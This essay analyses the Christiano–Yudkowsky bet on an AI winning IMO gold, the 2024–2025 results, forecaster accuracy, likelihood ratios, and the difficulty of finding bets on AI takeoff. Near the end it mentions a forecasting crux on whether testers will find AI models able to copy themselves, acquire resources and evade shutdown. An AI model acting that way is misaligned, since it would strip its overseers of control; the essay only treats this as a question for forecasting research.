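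But Christiano thought a gold would be little evidence about most of what they disagreed on. He called the bet mainly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It could not test whether trends continue, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend. It also could not test his claim that progress is smooth in areas where many people are competing, because few people had been working on theorem proving. His claim that investors will put large sums into economically important uses of AI before takeoff was untested too, because proving theorems is not one of those uses. He and Yudkowsky had looked for questions that bore on these points and had not found one they disagreed about.

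He also considered partial successes. A bronze or silver medal would not change his view, since he already gave one of those about a 20% chance. A gold in only some of the years, by an AI that could not solve the hardest problems, would move him in the same direction as a full success, but less. This last case occurred.

### A silver medal in 2024

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six IMO problems, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). They scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Even with another point, they would not have met the terms of the bet, because they needed two to three days of computation. Experts had translated the problems into a formal language, which Christiano was willing to allow.

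Some readers thought the translation had revealed the answer to Problem 6. The problem asked contestants to find the smallest possible value of a number and prove that it was the smallest, and the formal statement that AlphaProof proved already contained the answer, 2. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had helped assess the solutions, explained that nobody had told the system the answer. It had generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many with counterexamples, and worked on a shortlist of the rest.

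The result fitted Christiano's expectations of how a machine might come close to gold. He had worried most about a theorem prover that solved the easiest problems, the geometry and some of the more mechanical algebra, and then got lucky with a low threshold. He later called this scenario "a pretty good match" for 2024 and estimated that the same performance would earn gold in 10% to 20% of years. Traders took the result as a sign that Yudkowsky would probably win, and the price in Manifold's market on the bet reached about 69%.

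### What would count as a gold

Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to guess how each man would interpret terms the two had never fully agreed on. Early in 2025, one trader proposed running OpenAI's latest models on the 2024 IMO problems to settle the matter at once. A second trader objected that those models had not existed before the 2024 contest. According to Manifold, Christiano then said he would judge only by the 2025 IMO. A third trader worried that one of the bettors would concede that he was technically wrong but claim to have been right in spirit.

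Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a much longer clarification on Manifold. He would concede if someone credibly announced in public that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of the 2025 problems for a gold. Only fully correct solutions would count, although human contestants also earn points for incomplete ones. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. People could translate the problems for it, but the translation could not make a problem easier or supply an answer that contestants had to find themselves. Readers had raised this issue about problem 6 in 2024.

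The AI also had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. Christiano had a rule for companies that reported only how long their successful solutions took. If a system solved problem 4 almost instantly, solved one of the other two problems that day and failed on the third, he would assume that it had split its time equally between the two harder problems, spending two and a quarter hours on each. He would therefore accept a solution that took two hours and reject one that took three.

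Christiano's strictest condition was meant to limit the role of luck. Someone had to choose the software, its settings and the computers it would run on before the contest, and nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. A company could not enter a hundred systems, or one system a hundred times, and then announce only the best result. A hypothetical system with a 2% chance of a gold on each independent attempt would have an 87% chance of at least one gold in a hundred attempts. However, a system could produce many candidate proofs and pick the best by itself, since that is part of its ability. Christiano also let any number of companies make separate attempts and agreed to concede if one of them succeeded, so luck could still affect the result.

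He was more relaxed about enforcement. He expected companies to grade their own work and was willing to accept their conclusions if they looked defensible. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest and there was no sign of tampering, he would give it the benefit of the doubt.

The bet's deadline had been ambiguous since 2021. Christiano's terms referred to an AI built "before the IMO", but Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing "by end of 2025". Yudkowsky chose those words because the IMO Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest began, and he did not want to bet on whether a company would release its code. Christiano did not care about that requirement either, but the two deadlines still described different events. Christiano said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until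 the end of the year. If it could attempt any past IMO at any time, his probability would have been "much much higher", but he thought they had obviously not meant that.

The terms of the bet were not entirely clear. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky's sentence about the end of 2025 goes on to say that solving a set of past IMO problems the AI had not seen in training would count, for example. Christiano's 2022 post quoted the sentence only as far as the date, and the Manifold market copied the post. Yudkowsky had several chances to correct the terms and did not, which is a fair reason for holding him to Christiano's version. But if an AI had failed in July 2025 and then solved a collection of older problems in November, he could have pointed to his own words and claimed to have won. Christiano accepted that something like this could happen. He wrote that he would not love it if Yudkowsky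 claimed victory based on a late attempt at the 2025 problems, but that they would simply have been predicting different events.

### Two golds in July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Each company's model solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered. OpenAI ran its own test of its model on the published problems.

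Both models worked in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limits. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on answering IMO questions, which Christiano's terms did not forbid. The model explored many approaches in parallel before it gave a final answer, which Christiano's terms explicitly allowed. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade each proof and required them to agree.

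The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about results of this kind. He pointed out that a team of students would do far better if its leader could give them several days for each problem, rewrite the questions, submit only the best of six answers, or withdraw quietly when they failed. He declined to comment on any result whose methods had not been public before the contest. Christiano's conditions ruled out most of what Tao described, but nobody outside the companies could check that all of them had been met. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were correct but, as Luong and Lockhart acknowledged, did not examine the system that produced them. Christiano had to rely, as he had said he would, on the companies' claim that nobody had adjusted the models after seeing the problems.

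After OpenAI's announcement, a reader of Christiano's original post wrote that the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but looked close to a win for Yudkowsky. The market had jumped to 93%, from 45% a week earlier, on 12 July. The market resolved YES before the end of the year, and Christiano confirmed the result. The disagreement about dates never came up, because a gold in July by an AI built before the contest satisfied both versions.

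### The problem nobody's AI solved

Yudkowsky won on the medal, but Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was correct. In 2024 problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so under his rule problem 3 counted as the hardest. Google DeepMind's systems failed on both of that year's combinatorics problems. They did solve problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. Without the exception in the rule, they could have claimed the hardest problem, but the claim would still have failed because they exceeded the time limit. In 2025, traders on Manifold argued about how significant it was that the systems had solved problem 6. One thought AlphaProof had been lucky that the problem was a functional equation, a kind of algebra problem, and said it could not do combinatorics.

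In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 6. Contestants had to find the best way to cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares with rectangular tiles, leaving exactly one square in each row and column uncovered. Neither Google DeepMind's model nor OpenAI's solved it. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reported that 569 of the 630 contestants scored zero on it and six solved it completely. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* noted that the specialised AlphaProof had solved a hard problem a year earlier, so it was unclear whether language models had caught up with it.

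Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano could not win a bet with him on it. Christiano had also suggested in 2021 that if an AI did win gold, it would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would put that chance higher. Yudkowsky did not take this up either. The 2025 golds give some support to Christiano's opinion that AI would take longest to solve combinatorics problems. They also count against his expectations, because he had imagined a conventional theorem prover barely winning gold in an easy year, whereas the winners were language models that wrote their arguments in prose and needed five complete solutions.

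Combinatorics did not remain an obstacle for much longer. In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned perfect scores at the IMO, according to GMA Network and Chen (2026) in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

### What other forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records on many kinds of earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives both groups' probabilities for an IMO gold by 2025, which appear here with other forecasts from the period.

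| Forecaster | Date | Probability of a gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2021 | about 8% |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | at least 16% |
| Manifold, soon after opening | 2022 | 40% to 58% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Manifold | May 2025 | 82% |
| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | 45% |

The questions were not identical, since the Metaculus one followed the IMO Grand Challenge, whose open-source condition should have made a positive result less likely. Even so, Christiano's 8% was close to what informed people believed at the time, and more than three times the superforecasters' figure. Although he lost to Yudkowsky, he did better than the superforecasters, who were selected for their forecasting skill.

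Other people made better forecasts than Yudkowsky. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, based only on an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Another said he would take Yudkowsky's side and believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano agreed that this was plausible, though he guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. Early in 2023, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* announced a bet at even odds, which made sense only for someone who thought a gold more likely than not. The early Manifold traders were also much more accurate than either bettor, though the market was so new that one person could move the price a long way.

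People close to the work were not reliably better informed. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's successful attempt, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that in his first week at the company, a colleague asked him when a model would win gold. He thought it "really unlikely in 2025".

A forecaster could also have been right about the technology and still lost money because of how the bet was worded. Traders put about $1 million into a separate market, described in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, which used the IMO Grand Challenge and a prize called the AI Mathematical Olympiad as its sources. In the last trades listed, a contract that paid a dollar if the market resolved YES cost a tenth of a cent, even though two companies had reached gold. Yudkowsky had anticipated this problem in 2021, when he complained that the open-source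 condition could stop people from judging a true prediction true.

### Christiano's explanation of his error

In a clarification on Manifold before the 2025 contest, Christiano said he thought he had gone wrong mainly because AI had advanced quickly. Public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations, meaning he had given progress that fast only about a one in ten chance.

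While the market was still undecided, Christiano said that the world had turned out near the edge of what he expected. He based this on the silver medal and other published results, so it was a separate judgement about the pace of progress. It would have meant little after a loss, because anyone who gives an event an 8% chance and then sees it happen can say the same. The tournament results support that judgement. Across four AI questions, including the IMO, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. Since so many people were surprised on so many measures, the error was probably not peculiar to Christiano or to mathematics contests. Less flatteringly, the same figures could also mean that his whole range of expectations for AI was too low, as theirs was.

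Christiano named two other mistakes, which he thought mostly affected his first estimates. One was that people tend to overrate the difficulty of tasks in their own field. He knew contest mathematics well, and his snap judgement had been that a gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. He changed his mind after spending an hour or two looking at old contest papers and medal thresholds. Since he had learned nothing new about AI that week, he did not think the change had much to do with AI forecasting. But he thought the same bias, together with a wish to be consistent with his earlier public statements, had kept his final number too low.

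The other was what economists call adverse selection. Yudkowsky could look across everything Christiano believed about AI and pick the point where they differed most, and a person's most extreme opinions are more likely than the rest to be wrong. He had opened by asking for something that theorem provers could not do. Adverse selection probably explains only part of the loss, because Yudkowsky did not know Christiano's estimate when he asked, and Christiano had time to correct it before the terms were final. Christiano raised it from below 4% to 8%. Yudkowsky had said he might go higher than 16% if he looked into the question, but he did not change his figure.

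## How much should the result of one bet change an observer's mind?

Suppose an observer trusted Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views of AI equally before the bet. By the simplest calculation, the gold medals should have moved her from 50:50 to 67:33 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano proposed that calculation in 2022 but soon agreed with a critic that it gave too much weight to one result.

### Likelihood ratios and bits

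The observer compares the probabilities that the two views gave the result. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the ratio of the two, called the likelihood ratio, is 2. She multiplies her starting odds by this ratio. If she started at 1 to 1 between the two views, she ends at 2 to 1 in favor of Yudkowsky's.

Suppose there are 200 possible worlds, with Yudkowsky right about AI in 100 of them and Christiano right in the other 100. If each man's forecast is accurate in his own worlds, an AI wins gold in 16 of Yudkowsky's worlds and 8 of Christiano's. An observer who learns that an AI won gold must be in one of those 24 worlds, and 16 of them, or 67%, are Yudkowsky's. If she learns that no AI won gold, she must be in one of the other 176, and 92 of them, or only 52%, are Christiano's. This result favors Christiano only slightly because the two forecasts gave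 it similar probabilities, 92% and 84%, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

Christiano had less to gain because both men expected no gold, but the terms were still fair. Before the contests, the observer should have seen a 12% chance of moving 17 points towards Yudkowsky and an 88% chance of moving 2 points towards Christiano, so the expected shift was about zero.

Christiano counted the credit in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 is one bit, and a ratio of 1.1 is about an eighth of a bit. Bits from independent results can be added, because the likelihood ratios multiply. By this measure only the ratio matters, so a winner who gave the event 16% against the loser's 8% earns the same credit as one who gave it 67% against the loser's 33%, though Christiano guessed in a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky would want more credit for the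 less likely event.

A win for Yudkowsky gives the observer one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds in his favor but still leaves plenty of doubt. He would need seven independent wins of this size to move the observer from even odds past 100 to 1, since six doublings give 64 to 1 and seven give 128 to 1. Christiano would need 51 independent wins to move the observer past 100 to 1 in his favor, because each is worth only about an eighth of a bit.

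The figure of seven wins is misleadingly low because it assumes no losses. If Yudkowsky's 16% were accurate every time, he would lose about five bets in six, and each loss would shift the evidence an eighth of a bit toward Christiano. Yudkowsky would gain an average of a twentieth of a bit per bet, so he would need about 130 bets to reach 100 to 1. Fewer bets are needed when people disagree more sharply. If Ana's 40% and Ben's 10% were typical of their disagreements and Ana's numbers were accurate, about 15 bets would be enough.

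How much an observer should update also depends on their starting probability. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but raises 1% only to 2%.

### A few hours' thought

Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* originally said that an observer who had given him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if none did. A reader who quoted these sentences in a comment replied that they did not follow from the "one bit". The reader would multiply Yudkowsky's weight by 1.05 if an AI won gold and Christiano's by 1.005 otherwise, mainly because neither man had put much effort into the question. A factor of 1.05 moves an observer from 50% to 51%. Starting from even odds, it would take 95 such wins to reach 100 to 1.

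Christiano answered that his numbers were right for a "mixture of experts", a weighted average of forecasters that shifts weight towards whoever predicts better. He compared it to a prediction market where each man stakes his credibility. Another reader gave an example in which both start with 1,000 units of play money, and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. If there is a gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 and Christiano 667, a ratio of 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If there isn't, Christiano has 1,037 and Yudkowsky 963, a ratio of 1.08 to 1 in Christiano's favour, which is slightly below the exact figure because the reader rounded the odds.

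But Christiano then moved the sentences about weights to a footnote and wrote that he basically agreed the rule was "unreasonable as a prescription". He said the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, whereas observers want to know whose model of AI is right. He added that the result would overlap with other evidence about the two of them, so an observer who had already lowered their opinion of him for underestimating AI should not lower it by the full amount again.

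The history of the forecasts supports the critic. Christiano raised his forecast from 4% after looking up old exam papers. If he had stayed at 4%, the same gold medal would have counted as two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky instead of one, even though neither man's views on takeoff would have been different.

An observer can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the two forecasts follow from the two worldviews, and that otherwise both worldviews imply the same 12%. Yudkowsky's view then implies a 14% chance of a gold, and Christiano's implies 10%. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, so a gold moves her to 58% instead of 67%. To get the critic's ratio of 1.05, she would have to lower the 50% to about 7%.

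That seems too low, because both forecasts depended partly on general beliefs about how sudden and predictable AI progress is. A chance of 25% to 50% is easier to defend and gives a ratio of about 1.2 to 1.4.

The critic also wanted to use more information than the bet's yes-or-no result. A gold medal in 2022 would have changed the critic's mind more than one in 2025, but the bet counted both the same way.

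### An easy paper with one very hard problem

Part of the result depended on which problems the organisers happened to choose. Before the contest, the research group Epoch AI had warned about this in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). It called medals "a fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends only on how well the human contestants do, and people and machines find different problems hard.

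In August 2025, Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals revealed little about what new things AI could do. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 50 means "brutal". Chen rated the five problems that the AI systems solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they failed at 50. Since 2000, only one other contest had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems reached 50.

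AI could already handle problems like the first five. In May, Google had announced that a version of Gemini had solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30. When outside testers gave the 2025 IMO paper to models already on sale, the best one solved the problem rated 25, given four attempts, and came fairly close on two others. So solving five problems required no new ability, and failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. But Epoch AI saw an advance in reliability, because the winning models submitted one answer per problem and made no logical errors in five long proofs.

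Epoch AI's forecast shows how much the choice of problems can matter. Before the contest, it gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a really creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Two language models then solved problem 3. By the usual arithmetic, a forecaster who had said 20% instead would have scored two bits better than Epoch AI. But problem 3 was unusually easy that year, and Epoch AI found that the obvious approach was enough to solve it.

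Epoch AI's argument undermines the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet less than it might seem to, because Epoch AI compared the golds with what AI could do in the spring of 2025, and the two men had made their forecasts more than three years earlier. Epoch AI also wrote that the golds should change the mind of anyone who did not know that AI could solve problems of this difficulty. An observer who had followed the field since 2022 would already have moved towards Yudkowsky's view, for instance after the silver medal in 2024. If she moved the full distance again in July 2025, she would be counting the same progress twice.

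Both men also knew in 2022 that the problems might be easy, and Christiano had set his probability of a gold higher for that reason. So in principle the ratio of 2 already allows for luck. But it leaves out everything the observer learned about this particular gold, such as how hard the problems were and what kind of system solved them.

### What Christiano's own updates imply

Christiano had said he might make two updates after a gold. One was about transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and the other was about a hard, or abrupt, takeoff. Both concern the future of AI, whereas the ratio of 2 concerns which of two forecasters to trust, but the same method shows what he was assuming.

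His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 40% (2 to 3), which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. His probability of a hard takeoff would rise from 30% (3 to 7) to 50% (1 to 1), which implies a ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. Together with his 8% probability of a gold, these updates imply how likely he thought a gold would be if each prediction were true and if it were false.

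| If this is true | Chance of a gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by 2040 | 12.8% |
| It does not | 6.4% |
| Takeoff is hard | 13.3% |
| Takeoff is not hard | 5.7% |

The figures for transformative AI are plausible. If it is coming by 2040, AI was probably improving quickly between 2022 and 2025, which makes a gold more likely. However, some people expect transformative AI to take decades and still expect test scores to rise quickly, because they think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do useful work. A gold wouldn't surprise them, so it should hardly change their forecast.

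Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's answers to a survey about AI in 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate on the five benchmarks, but by a margin small enough to be chance (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results therefore did almost nothing to show which group was right about the longer run. Most respondents expected such machines by 2040, though, so the survey could not compare them with real sceptics.

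The winning systems give observers a reason to change their minds further about transformative AI. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that OpenAI did not use a "narrow, task-specific methodology" (announcement reproduced in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). A general model that can write long, correct proofs is closer to transformative AI than a program that can only write proofs.

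The same fact weakens the case for a hard takeoff, because general models fit steady improvement better than the burst of engineering effort that Christiano had expected to be behind a gold. Steady improvement would not have surprised Yudkowsky either. If both views made such a gold about equally likely, the likelihood ratio for a hard takeoff should be close to 1. With a ratio of 1.2, Christiano's 30% probability of a hard takeoff would rise to 34%, not 50%.

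### Bets that win or lose together

Adding up bits is correct only if the results would be independent whichever view is true. Bets between the same two people about AI often don't meet this condition. Suppose Ana and Ben bet on seven milestones and agree that all seven will arrive if investment in AI surges and none will if it doesn't. Ana gives a surge a 16% chance and Ben gives it 8%. If all seven arrive, Ana wins seven bets, but she was right about only one thing, the surge, so the observer should move to 2 to 1, not 128 to 1.

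The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament shows how large the error could be. On each of its four questions about AI performance, the experts gave the actual result a higher probability than the superforecasters did.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
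| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but all four results reflect the rapid improvement of language models. If that was the only surprise, the four questions provide little more evidence than one would, and the right ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1.

AI abilities that seem unrelated tend to improve together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how AI models rank on different tests, including mathematics, coding and reasoning. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0.68 for pairs of tests from different categories. Some of this correlation arises because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which is also why bets with similar deadlines tend to come out the same way. These figures don't measure how much forecasters'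 errors coincide, so an observer can't use them directly to discount a run of wins.

An observer can learn more from bets in different fields. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored all 38 of the tournament's questions that had an answer by 2025, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts had been more accurate on AI, but that lead disappeared once questions on subjects such as energy and weapons were included. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The energy experts and the AI experts were different people. Both groups had expected faster progress in their own technology than the superforecasters had, but only the AI experts were right.

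### Scoring many forecasts at once

Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he had imagined bets on eight events, each of which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave a 12% chance. If none of the events happened, Christiano would come out ahead by a factor of 2. If just one happened, Yudkowsky would come out ahead by a factor of about 1.6. Both men would have had a realistic chance to gain from such a portfolio, whereas Christiano could gain almost nothing from the single bet on the IMO.

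Two forecasters can get the same information without betting. Each gives probabilities for a list of questions and scores, on each question, the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The difference between their totals is one forecaster's lead over the other, in bits. They don't have to agree on odds or find a large disagreement, because even the difference between 60% and 50% affects the scores. If a third party writes the questions, neither forecaster can single out the other's most extreme opinion, which Christiano thought had happened to him.

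The 2025 survey shows how badly a single question can mislead. The median respondent expected AI to score 88% on a well-known coding test, but the best score was 81%. On a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. An observer who saw only the coding question would have concluded that people who expect rapid progress exaggerate, while the revenue question alone would have made them seem too cautious. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their own forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

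Repeated scoring can also show who learns from mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, that tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The report recommends using records like this to decide whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight.

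It is much less certain that skill at forecasting a few years ahead carries over to questions about the rest of the century. In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate forecasters on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than the least accurate, and the correlations between accuracy and worry were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy may still be relevant, since 38 questions on mixed subjects may be too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones, but this result does not support treating a winning record as evidence about extinction.

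The Forecasting Research Institute's project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would do most to change participants' minds. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether independent testers would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

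## Why is it hard to find a bet that captures a strategic disagreement?

A bet tests a strategic disagreement well only if its question meets three conditions. The two sides must give the event clearly different probabilities, or neither can earn much credit. The answer must come while people can still act on it. It must also change how at least one side sees the larger dispute. Many questions meet two conditions, but people who have searched hard for questions that meet all three have found very few.

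Suppose Ana expects AI to run most small businesses by 2050 and Ben does not. They could bet on that directly, but they would have to wait more than 20 years for the result. They could bet on whether an AI will pass an exam in restaurant management next year, but both are nearly certain that it will. They could also bet on whether their city will license an AI-run restaurant next year. Ana puts that at 80%, because she has heard that the mayor is keen, and Ben puts it at 20%. Both would like the odds and they would get a quick result, but it would mostly reflect the mayor's support, so they would learn little about their disagreement over 2050.

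The conditions conflict because Ana and Ben have watched the same AI systems, and both of their theories fit what they have seen. Such theories usually lead to similar forecasts for next year and different ones for 2050. When two people disagree sharply about next year, the cause is often something local, like the mayor, that has little to do with their theories.

### The search in 2021

In 2021, Christiano offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky wanted, but Yudkowsky could not find an event on which Christiano would have a strong opinion. Yudkowsky said that whenever he tried, Christiano told him that the present was too unlike the conditions his predictions were about. Yudkowsky admitted that he had a similar problem, because he thought the future was mostly unpredictable.

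One attempt to find a bet concerned EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games with far less practice than its predecessors, perhaps a quarter as much. Yudkowsky thought that such a leap, if real, refuted Christiano's view that AI improves gradually. Christiano replied that he was only mildly surprised, because few people worked on the problem and hardly any money depended on it. He expected smooth progress in crowded and valuable fields, and he expected transformative AI to come from work that attracted far more investment than language models did in 2021. When Yudkowsky asked, Christiano agreed that his view depended on that assumption. This clarified his view but ruled out most of the surprises they could have bet on in the near term, because no field of AI was yet as crowded as he had in mind.

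Christiano and Yudkowsky also failed to find a bet on machine translation. Christiano's median forecast for 2024 was real-time translation about as good as what a fairly skilled bilingual person could type. Yudkowsky guessed that they would both expect a competitive market with little profit. When he asked how surprising it would be if a small company beat Google, Christiano said he would have to look up the economics first. He also conceded that his prediction that new developments would start "small" relied on a judgement he had not explained.

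Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, suggested taking a basket of benchmarks and betting on how many would rise above their trends within two or three years. The bet would have been settled early and would have borne directly on whether progress is smooth. Yudkowsky liked it in principle but doubted that he and Christiano could find odds at which both would want to bet. Each man thought his theory fitted ordinary experience, so each would extrapolate from the recent data. If Yudkowsky pointed to a trend, Christiano would adopt it as his own forecast. Yudkowsky also expected benchmarks to stay on trend because developers aim at them. He thought people's impressions of a system's intelligence would be harder to manipulate, but also much harder to measure and bet on.

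Christiano and Yudkowsky finally differed in their forecasts about theorem proving, although Christiano thought the outcome would be little evidence about the rest of their dispute. After the IMO market resolved, a reader commented on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they had lost track of what had caused the disagreement.

### A bet that Yudkowsky could hardly collect

Yudkowsky had also tried starting with events that bore closely on the dispute. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he listed three that he thought more likely if Christiano was right: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ended, and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

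Christiano did not accept two of these as his predictions. He never expected many programmers to earn $10 million, and he thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after people had already faced the danger of misaligned AI. He suggested less extreme versions, such as a training run costing $1 billion, and assumed he gave them a much higher probability than Yudkowsky did. The outcome of a less extreme bet could not refute either man's worldview, but Christiano thought evidence rarely does that and usually just weakens a worldview a little.

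Christiano counter-offered a bet on four years of growth above 10% before 2045. That is a much lower bar than doubling the economy in four years, since growth of 10% a year enlarges it by 46% in that time, and doubling it takes about 19% a year. He considered a higher threshold, but he would have given it a lower probability, and he guessed that both sides would learn more by disagreeing about more likely events.

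Christiano could have collected as soon as the four years of growth were over. Yudkowsky expected AI to kill everyone before any such boom, which would leave nobody to pay him. Christiano therefore suggested paying him once there seemed to be too little time left for four years of growth, such as after a year of 50% growth that immediately followed a year of less than 10%. Christiano found this unsatisfying because the conditions were rather arbitrary and Yudkowsky would get the money just before the end. With a later deadline, Christiano would have thought the boom more likely and offered Yudkowsky better odds, but Yudkowsky would have found it even harder to win.

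If neither a boom nor a catastrophe had happened by 2045, Yudkowsky would win because the deadline had passed. But that result would mainly show that AI had developed slowly, and would not support his claim that takeoff will be abrupt when it comes.

The two men also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make surprising predictions. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

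### Eight weeks of looking for a better question

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic search in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

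Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

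Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions, and people spent about ten minutes on each. The researchers then chose four for about an hour's work. All would have an answer by 2030, except one question about growth by 2070.

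Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers used these estimates to work out the chance of a catastrophe if the event did not happen. They could then calculate how far each person should expect to change their mind on learning whether the event happened, and how much closer together or further apart two opponents should expect to end up.

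Rosenberg and colleagues invented two opponents to show what an ideal crux would look like. The first puts the risk of extinction at 1% and the second at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove more than 99% of their disagreement.

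The participants found nothing close to this. Their best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, 49 would expect this question to narrow their disagreement more than any other.

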